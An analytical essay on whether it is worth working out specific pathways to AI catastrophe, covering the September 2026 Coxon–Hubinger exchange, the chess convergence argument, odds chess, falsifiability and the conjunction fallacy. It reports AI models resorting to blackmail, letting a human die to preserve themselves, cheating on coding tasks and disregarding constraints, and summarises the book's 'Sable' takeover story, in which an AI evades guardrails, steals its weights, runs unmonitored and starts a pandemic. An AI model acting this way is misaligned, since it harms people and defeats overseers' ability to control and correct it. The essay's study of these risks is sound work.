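# Is it worth analysing specific AI catastrophe pathways that cannot be predicted?

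## What is in dispute when people ask how exactly AI would cause a catastrophe?

Research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) deals with harms on the scale of mass death, the collapse of essential services or, at the extreme, human extinction. A catastrophe pathway is a sequence of events that leads from an AI system, or someone's use of one, to such a harm. In the Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, Sam Schechner sorts most of the worries into two groups. The first is misuse, where a person uses a capable AI system to do something like create a new virus. The second is loss of control, where AI systems pursue their own goals and destroy humanity in the process.

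Nobody can predict in detail how AI would cause a catastrophe, and any specific account is probably wrong about the details. Some people conclude that working out such accounts teaches us nothing. Others think it shows which research, tests and safeguards matter most, whether or not any of the accounts comes true.

### The exchange of September 2026

Specialists had argued for years about how exactly AI would cause a catastrophe before the question reached the general public. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (the Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces the thread). Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on steering and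 controlling future AI systems, publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years, informally called p(doom), above 10%. Two days later Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, reported that Coxon's post had more than 150 million views, but called it vague, with no specific examples that the public or regulators could easily act on.

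Coxon more or less conceded the point about specifics. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), he wrote later that month that he needed to work on explaining exactly how AI would end humanity, and added, "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios."

Reporters have still tried to identify the mechanism. On PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), the presenter Geoff Bennett suggested that the warnings describe a theoretical chain of events involving a much more capable future system. His guest, Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal, agreed and described some of the steps. Models would begin to improve themselves without human help (recursive self-improvement), learn to reject human commands, gain control of drone swarms or robots, and decide that people are unnecessary to their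 objectives. But he also said that researchers themselves find it very hard to predict what happens after self-improvement begins.

In *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, carried by Scripps News, Brown (2026) examined the claim that AI could exterminate humanity within the decade and asked how software would kill 8.3 billion people. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts of AI development, said he could easily imagine a smarter AI system tricking a human into building and releasing a virus. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggested that a self-improving system might not need to trick a human and could use an automated laboratory instead. In Brown's paraphrase, Soares and others consider the details beside the point, because a self-improving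 AI would find methods humans cannot imagine.

Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, called this kind of appeal to an unfathomable superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) "handwaving" that is fine for conversation but not a basis for legislation. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that a scientific claim must be possible to disprove.

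This dispute is easy to confuse with others that ran alongside it. Some of Forlini's demands were for evidence of how the companies behave, such as emails, screenshots and instances of executives ignoring warning signs. A minute-by-minute description of the end of the world would not have met those demands. Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the real counter-argument lay in the framing, not in the numbers or probabilities. He thought the AI industry had won the right to set the terms of the debate. David Sacks, an investor and informal adviser to President Trump, has long suspected a bid for rules that would hobble smaller competitors. Any of these critics could be right about companies or motives, but that would not settle whether it is worth working out how a catastrophe would happen.

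The size of the risk is also a separate question, and the people in the exchange show that someone's p(doom) is a poor guide to whether they would fund a study of pathways. Soares thinks extinction is the most likely outcome and does not think he needs the details. Larsen also expects superintelligence unless people deliberately stop it, but he has tried to supply detailed pathways in two long reports, *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*. Xing doubts the doomsday story and demands a mechanism. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Los Angeles Times that the doomsday arguments are unsound and "sci-fi".

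Coxon and Hubinger both fear a later AI system that has improved itself more than they fear current models. Hubinger wrote that the risk from present models is low. Coxon, in remarks to CNN that appear in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, said that current models pose no risk of extinction and could at worst do a lot of damage to infrastructure by hacking. Explaining how AI would cause a catastrophe is hard partly because the answer depends on how a machine that nobody has built would behave, and tests on today's models can answer only part of that.

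### Four kinds of account

People in this debate use "scenario", "threat model" and "pathway" almost interchangeably, and much of the disagreement disappears once they distinguish the terms. An invented example can illustrate all three. The stated harm is a blackout that leaves a whole region without electricity for a week.

A **pathway** is the bare sequence of causes and events that leads to the harm. In one example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) breaks into a grid operator's office network, crosses into the control network, shuts off the power and damages equipment that takes days to replace.

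A **scenario** is one pathway told as a concrete story, with actors, dates and circumstances. For example, in February 2029 a logistics firm in Ohio leaves an AI agent running over a weekend with orders to cut the firm's energy costs. The agent steals an engineer's password, reaches the regional grid operator's controls and trips the breakers during a cold spell. The staff need nine days to restore power.

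A **threat model** is a structured account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps and with which capabilities. For the blackout, an analyst would describe an agent with internet access that nobody monitors overnight. The agent would need to be able to steal passwords, find unknown flaws in control software and keep to a plan for several days. The analyst would list the steps in order and the obstacles to each, such as a control network with no internet connection. The threat model would not include details such as the location in Ohio or the cold spell.

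A **risk model** is a set of pathways with explicit links between them, sometimes with probabilities attached. For example, the blackout could have a second pathway, in which a criminal gang orders the agent to attack. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that in a given year there is a 5% chance that an agent attempts the attack unprompted and a 30% chance that a gang orders one. Suppose also that any attempt has a 10% chance of reaching the controls, and that an attacker who reaches them has a 20% chance of causing a week-long outage. The unprompted pathway then contributes 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.001 and the criminal one 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.006, for a total of about 0.7% a year if the two are independent.

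The physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) warns in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* that each transition in such a chain needs its own argument, and that multiplying guesses can mislead because the uncertainties may be correlated. In the blackout example, an agent wayward and capable enough to attack a grid unprompted is probably also better than most at reaching the controls, so the same 10% should not be used for both steps.

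A wrong detail undermines some of these accounts much more than others. If the attack comes in 2031 from a hospital's agent in Spain, the scenario is false, but every step of the pathway may still be right. If the agent gets in through a contractor's laptop, the analyst has missed a way in, but the work on the control network still applies.

### Christiano's explanation

Years before Coxon's resignation, someone asked Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), why people had written so little about concrete threat models for AI catastrophe. Christiano said he was not sure but offered some guesses. He suggested that anything concrete is almost certainly wrong, so people doubt its usefulness and turn to vaguer stories, which may be accurate but less detailed. He also suggested that it is unclear what to do with a concrete story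 once someone has written it, and that most people have a more definite plan that excites them more.

His remaining guesses concern the writers. A detailed story will look obviously wrong to some reader with the right background, which is demoralizing, especially if that reader then uses the error against the author's whole view. The work is also slow and hard, and many of the people most interested in the future of AI expect progress so abrupt that they see less of a story to tell.

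These are one informed participant's guesses, and only some of them bear on whether the work is worth doing. Fear of embarrassment and lack of time would keep detailed accounts scarce even if they were very useful. Christiano himself thought detailed accounts were something of a public good, useful to people with a wide range of views, including sceptics.

The questioner pushed back, having assumed that researchers choose projects based on the threat they have in mind. On this view, someone who fears a world run by AI systems that no human can comprehend would work on different things from someone who fears a single system with a subtly wrong objective. Christiano answered that he mostly doubted the value of fleshing out a particular story, and had less doubt about thinking through particular questions, such as how explicitly future systems will represent their preferences. In the terms above,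 he doubted the value of scenarios but not most of the value of threat models.

### The argument for worthlessness

The case against all such work, scenarios and threat models alike, runs as follows.

1. Nobody can predict any single pathway with confidence.
2. Nobody can complete the list of pathways.
3. Analysing pathways has value only if it yields a confident prediction or a complete list.
4. So analysing pathways has no value.

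The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Few people in the debate would put much effort into disputing premise 1. Christiano grants it for concrete stories, and Coxon nearly does. According to Brown, even Larsen's most optimistic scenario ends with the machines taking over at "some vague juncture". Premise 2 looks nearly as safe where the threat is a self-improving system, because if Soares is right that such a system would devise methods nobody has imagined, no existing list could include them.

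The September participants, including those least persuaded by talk of doom, rejected the remaining premise, premise 3, in practice. Xing responded to the story of an engineered plague that assembling a virus depends on sequence, temperature and order, and that laws and law enforcement already control the supply chains for dangerous materials. Khlaaf responded to the nuclear story that the facilities have no connection to the public internet, and that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, got in on a USB drive. Both examined a specific pathway and found the step where it fails. If analysis were worthless unless it predicted or completed something, their rebuttals would be worthless too.

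Soares, on the other side of the dispute, similarly draws a practical instruction from a pathway. He describes robots that can build power plants, factories and more robots, says that at some moment humans would silently pass the point of no return, and concludes that people have to stop before then.

The Los Angeles Times reports that researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, concluded in 2025 that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command and control systems have strict safeguards. They added that this could change if governments build AI models into the chain of decisions that leads to a launch, or if models gain unauthorized access. The researchers identified a condition that a government can control, and they did so without predicting a war or listing every way one might start. Their judgement could be mistaken, but a defence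 ministry can still use it when deciding whether to put a language model into that chain. Davila Montenegro argues more generally that researchers can analyse events that have no historical frequency by investigating mechanisms, testing components and collecting expert judgements.

Premise 3 still has some merit, because safeguards on the routes people can foresee may be worth little if the danger comes by another route, and a capable adversary will look for one they have not foreseen. The premise is therefore most plausible for a superintelligence choosing its own method, and much weaker for accidents or a criminal gang with ordinary skills. On a milder version, which is harder to dismiss, analysis is valuable in proportion to the share of the total risk it covers. Anyone who accepts that version can no longer conclude that the work has no value, and has to ask how large the uncovered share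 is.

Another complaint is that the people doing the analysis lack the relevant expertise. *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, in Talking Points Memo, endorses a point from Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, that most of the insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields from which they expect it to come. Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar, told Brown much the same about AI people's knowledge of nuclear weapons. If Marcus and Lin are right, the existing accounts are probably poor. The obvious remedy is to bring in virologists and weapons specialists, but that makes sense only if good accounts would be worth having.

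### What "worthless" can mean

People who call pathway analysis worthless may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched.

Critics of pathway analysis may mean that it does not make anyone's beliefs about whether, when or how a catastrophe will happen more accurate. An article in Talking Points Memo criticises probability estimates on similar grounds. AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at under 10%, over 10% or above 50%, and the author sees no framework that could produce such figures. A chain of imagined events does not obviously provide one.

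They may mean that the analysis does not improve decisions. Suppose engineers work on the blackout model for a month and still put the yearly risk at 0.7%, but notice that both pathways run through the same remote-maintenance connection. They can cut that connection, so the work was useful even though their forecast did not change. Suppose instead they learn that an attack is more likely in winter than in summer. Their beliefs are now more accurate, but if they would have taken the same precautions all year anyway, their decisions are no better.

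Critics may also mean that the analysis makes beliefs or decisions worse. A vivid story might persuade readers that an unlikely event is likely, or draw money towards one pathway just because someone wrote about it. This objection includes Christiano's worry that readers will use an error of detail to dismiss a sound concern, and Guerrero-Saade's suspicion that the frontier labs find doomsday arguments tempting because they help with recruitment. It is the most serious objection, but the numbered argument doesn't support it. If all four steps were true, they would show only that pathway analysis is a waste of time. To show that it does harm, a critic needs evidence of how it affects the people who read it or act on it.

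## Can an outcome be predicted when the route to it cannot?

Soares relies on an argument about chess when he sets the details aside. A weak player facing a champion can predict that the champion will win without being able to predict the champion's moves. If people stood in the same relation to a superintelligence, they could know that they would lose without knowing how, and studying pathways would add little to the forecast.

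### Kasparov, Stockfish and the drive to the airport

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Soares's co-author, set out the argument in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He asked what he could mean by calling Garry Kasparov a better player than an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G", when his own chess was too weak to tell their moves apart. In any position, he would guess the same next move for both men. He answered that he expected a game between them to end in one of the vast number of positions that count as wins for Kasparov, and that a draw or a loss would prove him wrong.

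His other example is a drive to the airport in a strange city. The passenger cannot predict a single turn but confidently predicts the arrival, because he believes that the driver wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city. One reader commented under the essay that this is not strange, because every control system works the same way. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C cannot predict when the heating will switch on, but can predict the temperature, since the thermostat switches the heating on and off to produce it.

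Yudkowsky and Soares update the argument in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On the page *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* they replace Kasparov with Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human. They conclude that the smarter an AI system is, the harder it is to predict exactly what it will do, and the easier it is to predict that it will reach the outcome it is steering toward. They also explain how someone can be surer of a game's result than of the moves that produce it, even though the rules of chess fix everything. They say that nobody can work out all the consequences of the rules, so a weaker player learns something about chess when a stronger one makes a surprising move.

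### Adding up the routes

The convergence claim applies this to the future of AI: most possible routes end in the same outcome, so the outcome is predictable though the route is not. On the supplement's page *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write, "When almost all pathways have the same endpoint, that endpoint is predictable." The probability theory behind this is a single formula:

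P(outcome) = Σ P(route) × P(outcome given route)

The routes in the sum do not overlap, and together they cover every possibility. If there are 100 routes with a probability of 1% each, and 90 of them always end in catastrophe while the other ten never do, the probability of catastrophe is 90 × 0.01 × 1 + 10 × 0.01 × 0 = 0.9. A prediction of catastrophe then has a 90% chance of being right, even though a guess at the particular route has only a 1% chance.

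So someone can consistently believe that every specific story is improbable and still be 90% sure of the outcome. But the formula requires the probability of each route and how reliably that route leads to the outcome, and the phrase "almost all pathways" gives neither. If the ten safe routes have a probability of 5% each and the ninety others share the remaining 50%, nine routes in ten still end in catastrophe, but the probability of catastrophe is only 50%. If each of the ninety routes in the original example ends in catastrophe only half the time, the probability falls from 90% to 45%.

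In chess, people can predict the result without this sum because they know that the engine is trying to win, that it is much better at this than its opponent, and that the game starts from a position in which being better is enough. The argument applies to AI only to the extent that these three conditions hold there.

### A known goal

The rules of chess give both players their goal, so we know what Stockfish is trying to achieve. Yudkowsky and Soares insist that people don't know this about a future AI system. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another page of the supplement, they observe that two minds that are very good at predicting will make similar predictions, because there is only one reality to predict, but that two minds that are very good at steering can steer towards completely different outcomes.

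By itself, the chess argument shows only that a superintelligence would probably get what it wants. If it wanted people to flourish, then by the same reasoning they probably would.

Yudkowsky and Soares need a second argument to get from there to extinction. They argue that systems with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means, such as energy and computers, a tendency that researchers call instrumental convergence. Soares told Scripps News that if escaped AI systems have any goal that more computers would serve, and don't care about people, then by default they will transform the world into something humans cannot survive. His prediction is like that of a passenger who doesn't know where the driver is going but can reasonably expect a stop for fuel. But predicting extinction also requires knowing that the AI systems don't care about people.

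Soares and Yudkowsky think current training methods are likely to produce indifference, much as evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction but produced creatures that love ice cream. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the comparison because natural selection can influence a brain only through the genome, which holds very little information by comparison, whereas training directly adjusts every parameter of a neural network. They think a child's upbringing is a better analogy: someone raised in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, adds that evolution, unlike training, had no engineers pausing it to run tests and make changes.

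Neither side has settled how training shapes goals. Analysing specific catastrophe pathways would not help them much, because this is a question about machine learning that someone could answer without describing a catastrophe.

### A large advantage in skill

The closer Mr. G comes to Kasparov in strength, the harder it is to predict who will win. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a very wide gap, comparing a war between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. A superintelligence has a huge advantage by definition, so the open question is whether the first AI system to act against humanity would have one too.

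Barnett and his co-authors think that if the route cannot be predicted, the outcome cannot be either. They place agents on a long continuum from those with no power to those that could take over the world. Microsoft is somewhere in the middle, since nobody can easily shut it off but it cannot conquer everyone. They argue that AI systems will pass through that middle range, where people will be able to see problems and correct them. The book's reply is a parable about captive dragons, in which it hardly matters how fast the dragons grow up if the adults will kill you either way. Another argument in the book is that engineers learn little about systems that can kill everyone by testing systems too weak to do so. Kraus finds no clear reason in the book to expect such a clean break between the two.

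Chess also forbids outside help. A weak player who could consult a second copy of Stockfish would no longer be weak, and Kraus notes that there could be billions of capable AI agents by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, some of which people might use to watch the others. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to steer these helpers well enough to keep them on humanity's side. The dispute therefore depends again on the AIs' goals. If alignment works tolerably well for the helpers, humanity's disadvantage in skill may be much smaller than in the chess comparison.

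### A position from which skill suffices

Chess players can test the remaining condition with odds chess, in which the stronger side starts without one or more pieces. Enough missing pieces can cancel out any advantage in skill. According to *Search-contempt* (2025), a paper on a search method for chess engines, before 2023 even the best engines could not consistently win at odds against players rated above 2000 by FIDE, the international chess federation. Such players are strong amateurs, well below a grandmaster's rating of about 2500. The results changed after the developers of the engine Leela Chess Zero trained networks specifically to play with a piece missing.

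Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, played three matches against these bots. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura lost heavily at knight odds, where Leela starts without a knight, lost again when it started without a rook, and drew when it started without its queen in bullet games, with about a minute per player. His two points from 16 games at knight odds were a good score, given that players in the world's top 50 had scored 4%, with no wins, in 80 earlier games against the same version (Chessdom, *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela*).

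More time to think helps the human a great deal. In Jerusalem in November 2025, 17 players with an average rating near 2170 played Leela at rook odds, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela, moving at blitz speed, won more than half the games but performed about 600 rating points below its level at the same odds in blitz. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin beat it in a slow match at knight odds, discussed in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. In 2026, Leela's operators offered 300 dollars to the first titled player to beat it over 30 blitz games in which Leela started without its queen and the human without a knight. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong succeeded, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

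| Leela starts without | Speed | Opponent | Result for Leela | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a knight | blitz | Nakamura | won 14–2 | Kaufman |
| a rook | blitz | Nakamura | won 9.5–4.5 | Kaufman |
| its queen | bullet | Nakamura | drew the match | Kaufman |
| a rook | classical | 17 players in Jerusalem | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses | Leela Chess Zero |
| its queen, for the opponent's knight | blitz | Xiong | lost 14–20 | Leela Chess Zero |

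These figures come mostly from the people who run the bots, and some of the matches are short, but the pattern is still clear. The engine is far stronger in every row, but the result also depends on the missing material, the time control and the opponent. Anyone who knew only that Leela plays far better than Xiong would have predicted the wrong result for that match.

If a conflict with a rogue AI system were a chess game, humanity would start with extra pieces, because people own the laboratories, power stations and chip factories and can switch computers off. Soares and Kraus in effect disagree about how large this advantage is. Soares thinks it would not be enough, because he has in mind a system that "can start from almost nothing and wind up with its own nukes". Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power, and doubts that even a superhuman system could quickly invent something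 like microscopic self-replicating factories.

Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who helps run the bots, can estimate that rook odds make a fair slow game for a player rated about 2400, and knight odds for one rated about 2600. He can do so because people had played more than a million games against the bots by December 2025. Nobody has a similar record of AI systems trying to overpower humanity, so any estimate has to come from examining the obstacles they would face.

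Odds chess offers only limited reassurance. Grandmasters now lose at blitz with a material lead that was safe for a good amateur a few years ago, and the bots' operators report that a human needs to be close to International Master strength just to break even in blitz with an extra queen. An AI system at large in the world might make up for an initial disadvantage by earning money and acquiring computers, an option that a chess engine missing a rook does not have. People can also strengthen their own position by securing laboratories and data centres before any contest begins.

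### What nobody can predict

If nothing about a superintelligence can be predicted, the convergence claim fails, as does every predicted pathway. Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof in *Unpredictability of AI* that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even knowing its final goals. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

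The proof is narrower than its title suggests. It gives reason to doubt that anyone could accurately predict all of a more intelligent system's decisions, but a person can predict some of them, as chess players do whenever a master has only one sensible recapture. The proof also doesn't account for other methods of prediction. Someone who isn't clever might learn the system's next decision by running an exact copy of it in identical conditions. Yampolskiy himself says that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible, and concludes that AI can be made safer but not perfectly safe.

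He also collects several views on what people can still foresee. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that anyone who knew a superintelligence's values could say roughly what world it would build. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that the laws of physics rule out some possibilities whoever is in charge. No intelligence should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, because chemists understand that domain well. Human psychology, by contrast, is complicated and poorly understood, and discoveries of ways to exploit it have often come as a surprise. So how much an analyst can say about a pathway depends a good deal on the domain it passes through. For example, an analyst can't calculate whether a guard will change his mind the way they could calculate whether a chemical reaction will occur.

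Karl Popper gave a more general argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, because anyone who could say today what they will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history. The physicist David Deutsch builds on this in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he distinguishes prediction, which follows from good explanations, from prophecy, which claims to know what is not yet knowable.

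Popper and Deutsch give good reason to distrust any scenario that names the undiscovered technology a superintelligence will use. Their argument is much weaker against pathways that rely on things people already understand, such as stolen passwords and known pathogens. Popper also did not claim to rule out every social prediction, and in particular he did not rule out predictions of what will happen if certain conditions hold.

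Popper's argument creates a difficulty for the convergence claim. Whether AI ends in catastrophe depends partly on what people discover about aligning and containing it, so to claim that nearly every route ends badly is to predict that they will not discover enough in time. The book's central thesis is that everyone will die if someone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. This partly avoids the difficulty because it is a conditional claim about the inadequacy of present knowledge, which people can assess now. Popper's argument does weaken a forecast that catastrophe will actually happen, because that forecast also assumes that somebody will build superintelligence before knowledge improves.

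### Testing a claim that has no mechanism

A forecast that names no mechanism can still meet the requirement behind Khlaaf's objection, that a scientific claim has to be possible to disprove. Yudkowsky's prediction about Kasparov, for example, includes no moves, but one game could refute it.

The extinction claim is harder to test than the claim that a strong chess player will win. People have watched strong players win thousands of games, but human extinction can happen at most once, and nobody would be left to record it. Survival tests the claim only weakly. If humanity is still here in 2036, that will refute anyone who was certain of doom within ten years, but it will count little against Hubinger's estimate of something over 10%, which leaves plenty of room for survival.

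A claim is much easier to examine when it comes with a stated mechanism. In 1942 physicists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts how Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reactions could release energy faster than the air would dissipate it, and found that they could not. They could reject that route to catastrophe without setting off a bomb because the worry specified a process with quantities in it. They would have had nothing to calculate if someone had only warned that such a powerful weapon was bound to destroy the world somehow.

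Barnett and his co-authors make the objection at greatest length. They are hardly neutral, since they work at Mechanize, a company that says its critics believe its work will destroy the world. But their demand is moderate, because they ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, not for a chance to observe an unfriendly superintelligence. They call a theory that covers only future superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable".

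The best reply to Khlaaf accepts that demand. The convergence claim rests on intermediate claims about the goals and capabilities of AI systems, and researchers can test many of these on existing systems. Yudkowsky and Soares offer six lines of evidence for the claims about goals. Their evidence includes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, several models choosing to let a human die to save themselves in a scenario Anthropic constructed, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks. They say this looks just like what their theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and his co-authors answer that such behaviour is rare, and that blackmail and cheating, as distinctly human vices, support a theory of human drives instead.

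When both sides can claim the same observations as support, their theories are too loose for us to choose between them on that evidence. It is hard to judge how "alien" a behaviour is, but it would be easier to measure how often unwanted behaviour occurs. If it becomes rarer as models grow more capable, including in situations their developers never trained them for, that should count against Yudkowsky and Soares. If it persists or grows worse despite repeated fixes, that should count against Barnett's confidence that developers can make AI safe by deploying it and fixing what goes wrong. The news since then has not been encouraging for Barnett's side. In September 2026, according to Scripps News, OpenAI disclosed new cases of misalignment, including an unreleased model that told itself to disregard its normal constraints. But these cases don't show the rate of unwanted behaviour, which we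 would need to know to settle the matter.

Yudkowsky and Soares also have to count an AI's good behaviour as evidence. They write that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its internal state, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and his co-authors compare this reasoning to suspecting a colleague who brings in homemade cookies of plotting to poison the office. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody trained the colleague to act friendly. Still, if blackmail in an experiment raises the probability that an AI has dangerous goals, then the absence of blackmail in an experiment that could have produced it must lower that probability, at least slightly.

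Tests of this kind mainly provide evidence about the first two conditions, goals and skill. For the third, researchers have to test obstacles, for example by checking whether an AI agent can copy itself out of a company's servers or whether a laboratory would fill a suspicious order. Before they can set up such a test, they have to identify the step they want to test.

### Why the book tells only one story

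*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* devotes three chapters to a scenario about an AI system called Sable. As Kraus summarises it, Sable gets around its safety guardrails, steals its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) and runs an unmonitored copy of itself. It gains access to biology laboratories, starts a pandemic and improves itself into a superintelligence. Later it invents microscopic self-replicating factories, covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels, and launches probes into space.

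The authors do not expect any of this to happen as written. They say they chose the set-up because it is plausible and easy to write, and set it in the near future to avoid inventing decades of background. They call their story "more plausible, and thus less realistic", because the real future will be full of odd accidents that readers would not believe in a novel. They also sketch other openings. In one, AI progress stalls for years until someone finds a better algorithm. In another, there is never a breakthrough, and AI spreads slowly through the economy until, one ordinary day, AI systems acting together are able to push humanity aside.

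Yudkowsky and Soares give two reasons for including Sable's story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It ties the abstract arguments together, and some readers find the danger more real once they can picture it. But the general arguments in the first part of the book are meant to support the conclusion, so an error in the story should not undermine it.

Some people who expect a very fast takeover would say only that everyone suddenly dies, without describing how. They think any guess about the technology makes the story less probable, by the conjunction rule, and that such guesses are too likely to be false to be informative. Others who also fear a fast takeover would still offer a few guesses as illustrations.

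There is a good case for saying nothing about Sable's microscopic factories, because no reader can check whether a superintelligence would build them and nobody would choose a precaution based on that guess. The case is much weaker for the earlier steps, which involve companies and laboratories that exist now. Kraus goes through several of these steps and suggests a response to each. Developers could take warning signs more seriously, tighten security around model weights and use cheap language models to monitor stronger ones, and biology laboratories could tighten their own security. He could not have drawn these suggestions from an account that said only that everyone suddenly dies.

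### Whether the convergence claim depends on routes

A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* asked whether gravity must be a genius, since anyone can predict that a pinball will end up in the hole, even without calculating the bounces. Another replied that people do consider the ball's possible paths when they make this forecast, but too quickly to notice. The ball can roll further down from almost every point on the table, and the forecast changes if someone blocks the hole. A third saw a difference between the pinball and a chess game played by Kasparov. Someone who knew the odds of every bounce could work out where the ball ends up, but someone who knew the odds of each of Kasparov's moves could not predict the result without also knowing that he is trying to win.

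The part of the AI forecast about goals is like the Kasparov example and requires no pathway. The part about position is like the pinball, because it depends on whether something blocks the way. Even the thermostat prediction has this second part. Someone can predict a steady 20°C without knowing when the heating will come on, but only if the heater can replace the heat that the room loses on the coldest night. They need some facts about the obstacles that every sequence of events must overcome, but not the full sequence.

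Yudkowsky and Soares seem to recognise this in practice. They write that ten stories, or a hundred, might be more convincing than one, because they would show how many pathways lead to ruin and how narrow the good ones are. They also invite doubters to write a detailed story in which everything goes well, and report that such stories tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. Both exercises examine routes, if only in rough classes.

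A hundred stories would prove less than they seem to if they all made the same assumptions, because each would only test those assumptions again. For example, they might all share the assumptions of Sable's world, where, as Kraus points out, the developers do no real safety testing, there are no meaningful AI regulations, intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects that an AI system started the plague.

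In the earlier example, suppose that 60 of the 90 catastrophic routes require the AI system to steal its own weights, and that developers make such theft impossible. If those 60 routes now end safely, the probability of catastrophe falls from 90% to 30%. But a capable system will look for another route, and if it always finds one of the other 30 catastrophic ones, the probability stays at 90%. The true figure could lie anywhere between, depending on how easily the system can switch. The passenger is sure of reaching the airport because the driver can switch roads, but he would be wrong if the airport were on an island and the only bridge were closed. Finding out whether AI catastrophes depend on a shared step like that bridge requires analysing the specific routes.

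## Does adding detail to a scenario make it less credible?

People who say that everyone suddenly dies, without describing how, are right that a more detailed story would be less probable. But psychologists have repeatedly found that a plausible detail makes people believe a story more. Critics of AI scenarios often cite this finding, though the same research also suggests that people underrate dangers nobody has described to them.

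### The conjunction rule

Take any two events, A and B. B happens either together with A or without it, so:

P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B without A)

The last term cannot be negative, so P(A and B) cannot be greater than P(B). By the same reasoning, it cannot be greater than P(A). This is the conjunction rule, and it holds whether or not the two events influence each other.

A related formula gives the cost of each detail:

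P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A given B)

Adding a detail to a scenario lowers its probability unless the outcome could not happen without that detail. In the invented blackout model, an AI agent has a 0.7% chance of causing a week-long outage each year, and attacks ordered by a criminal gang account for 0.6 percentage points of that. If these attacks are equally likely in every month, the probability of a gang-ordered outage in February is 0.05%. Specifying that it happens in Ohio lowers the probability further. But every outage in the model requires the attacker to reach the grid's controls, so adding only that step leaves the probability at 0.7%.

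A scenario with a date, a place and a cast is almost certain not to happen as written, even if its author understands the danger perfectly. Yudkowsky mocked futurists for such detailed predictions in *Burdensome Details*, long before he co-wrote the story of Sable. He asks "Where did that specific detail come from?" when an imaginary futurist brings China into a prediction.

### Why detail persuades

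Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people follow the conjunction rule. They described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option can't be more probable than the first, but 85% chose it. In another version, participants chose which statement they would bet on to win a hypothetical 10 dollars, and 56% still chose the longer one.

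Training helped, though not reliably. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on a version with a rating scale. Doctors did worse than the students on questions in their own field. When practising internists ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood, on average 91% ranked an unusual symptom together with a typical one above the unusual symptom alone.

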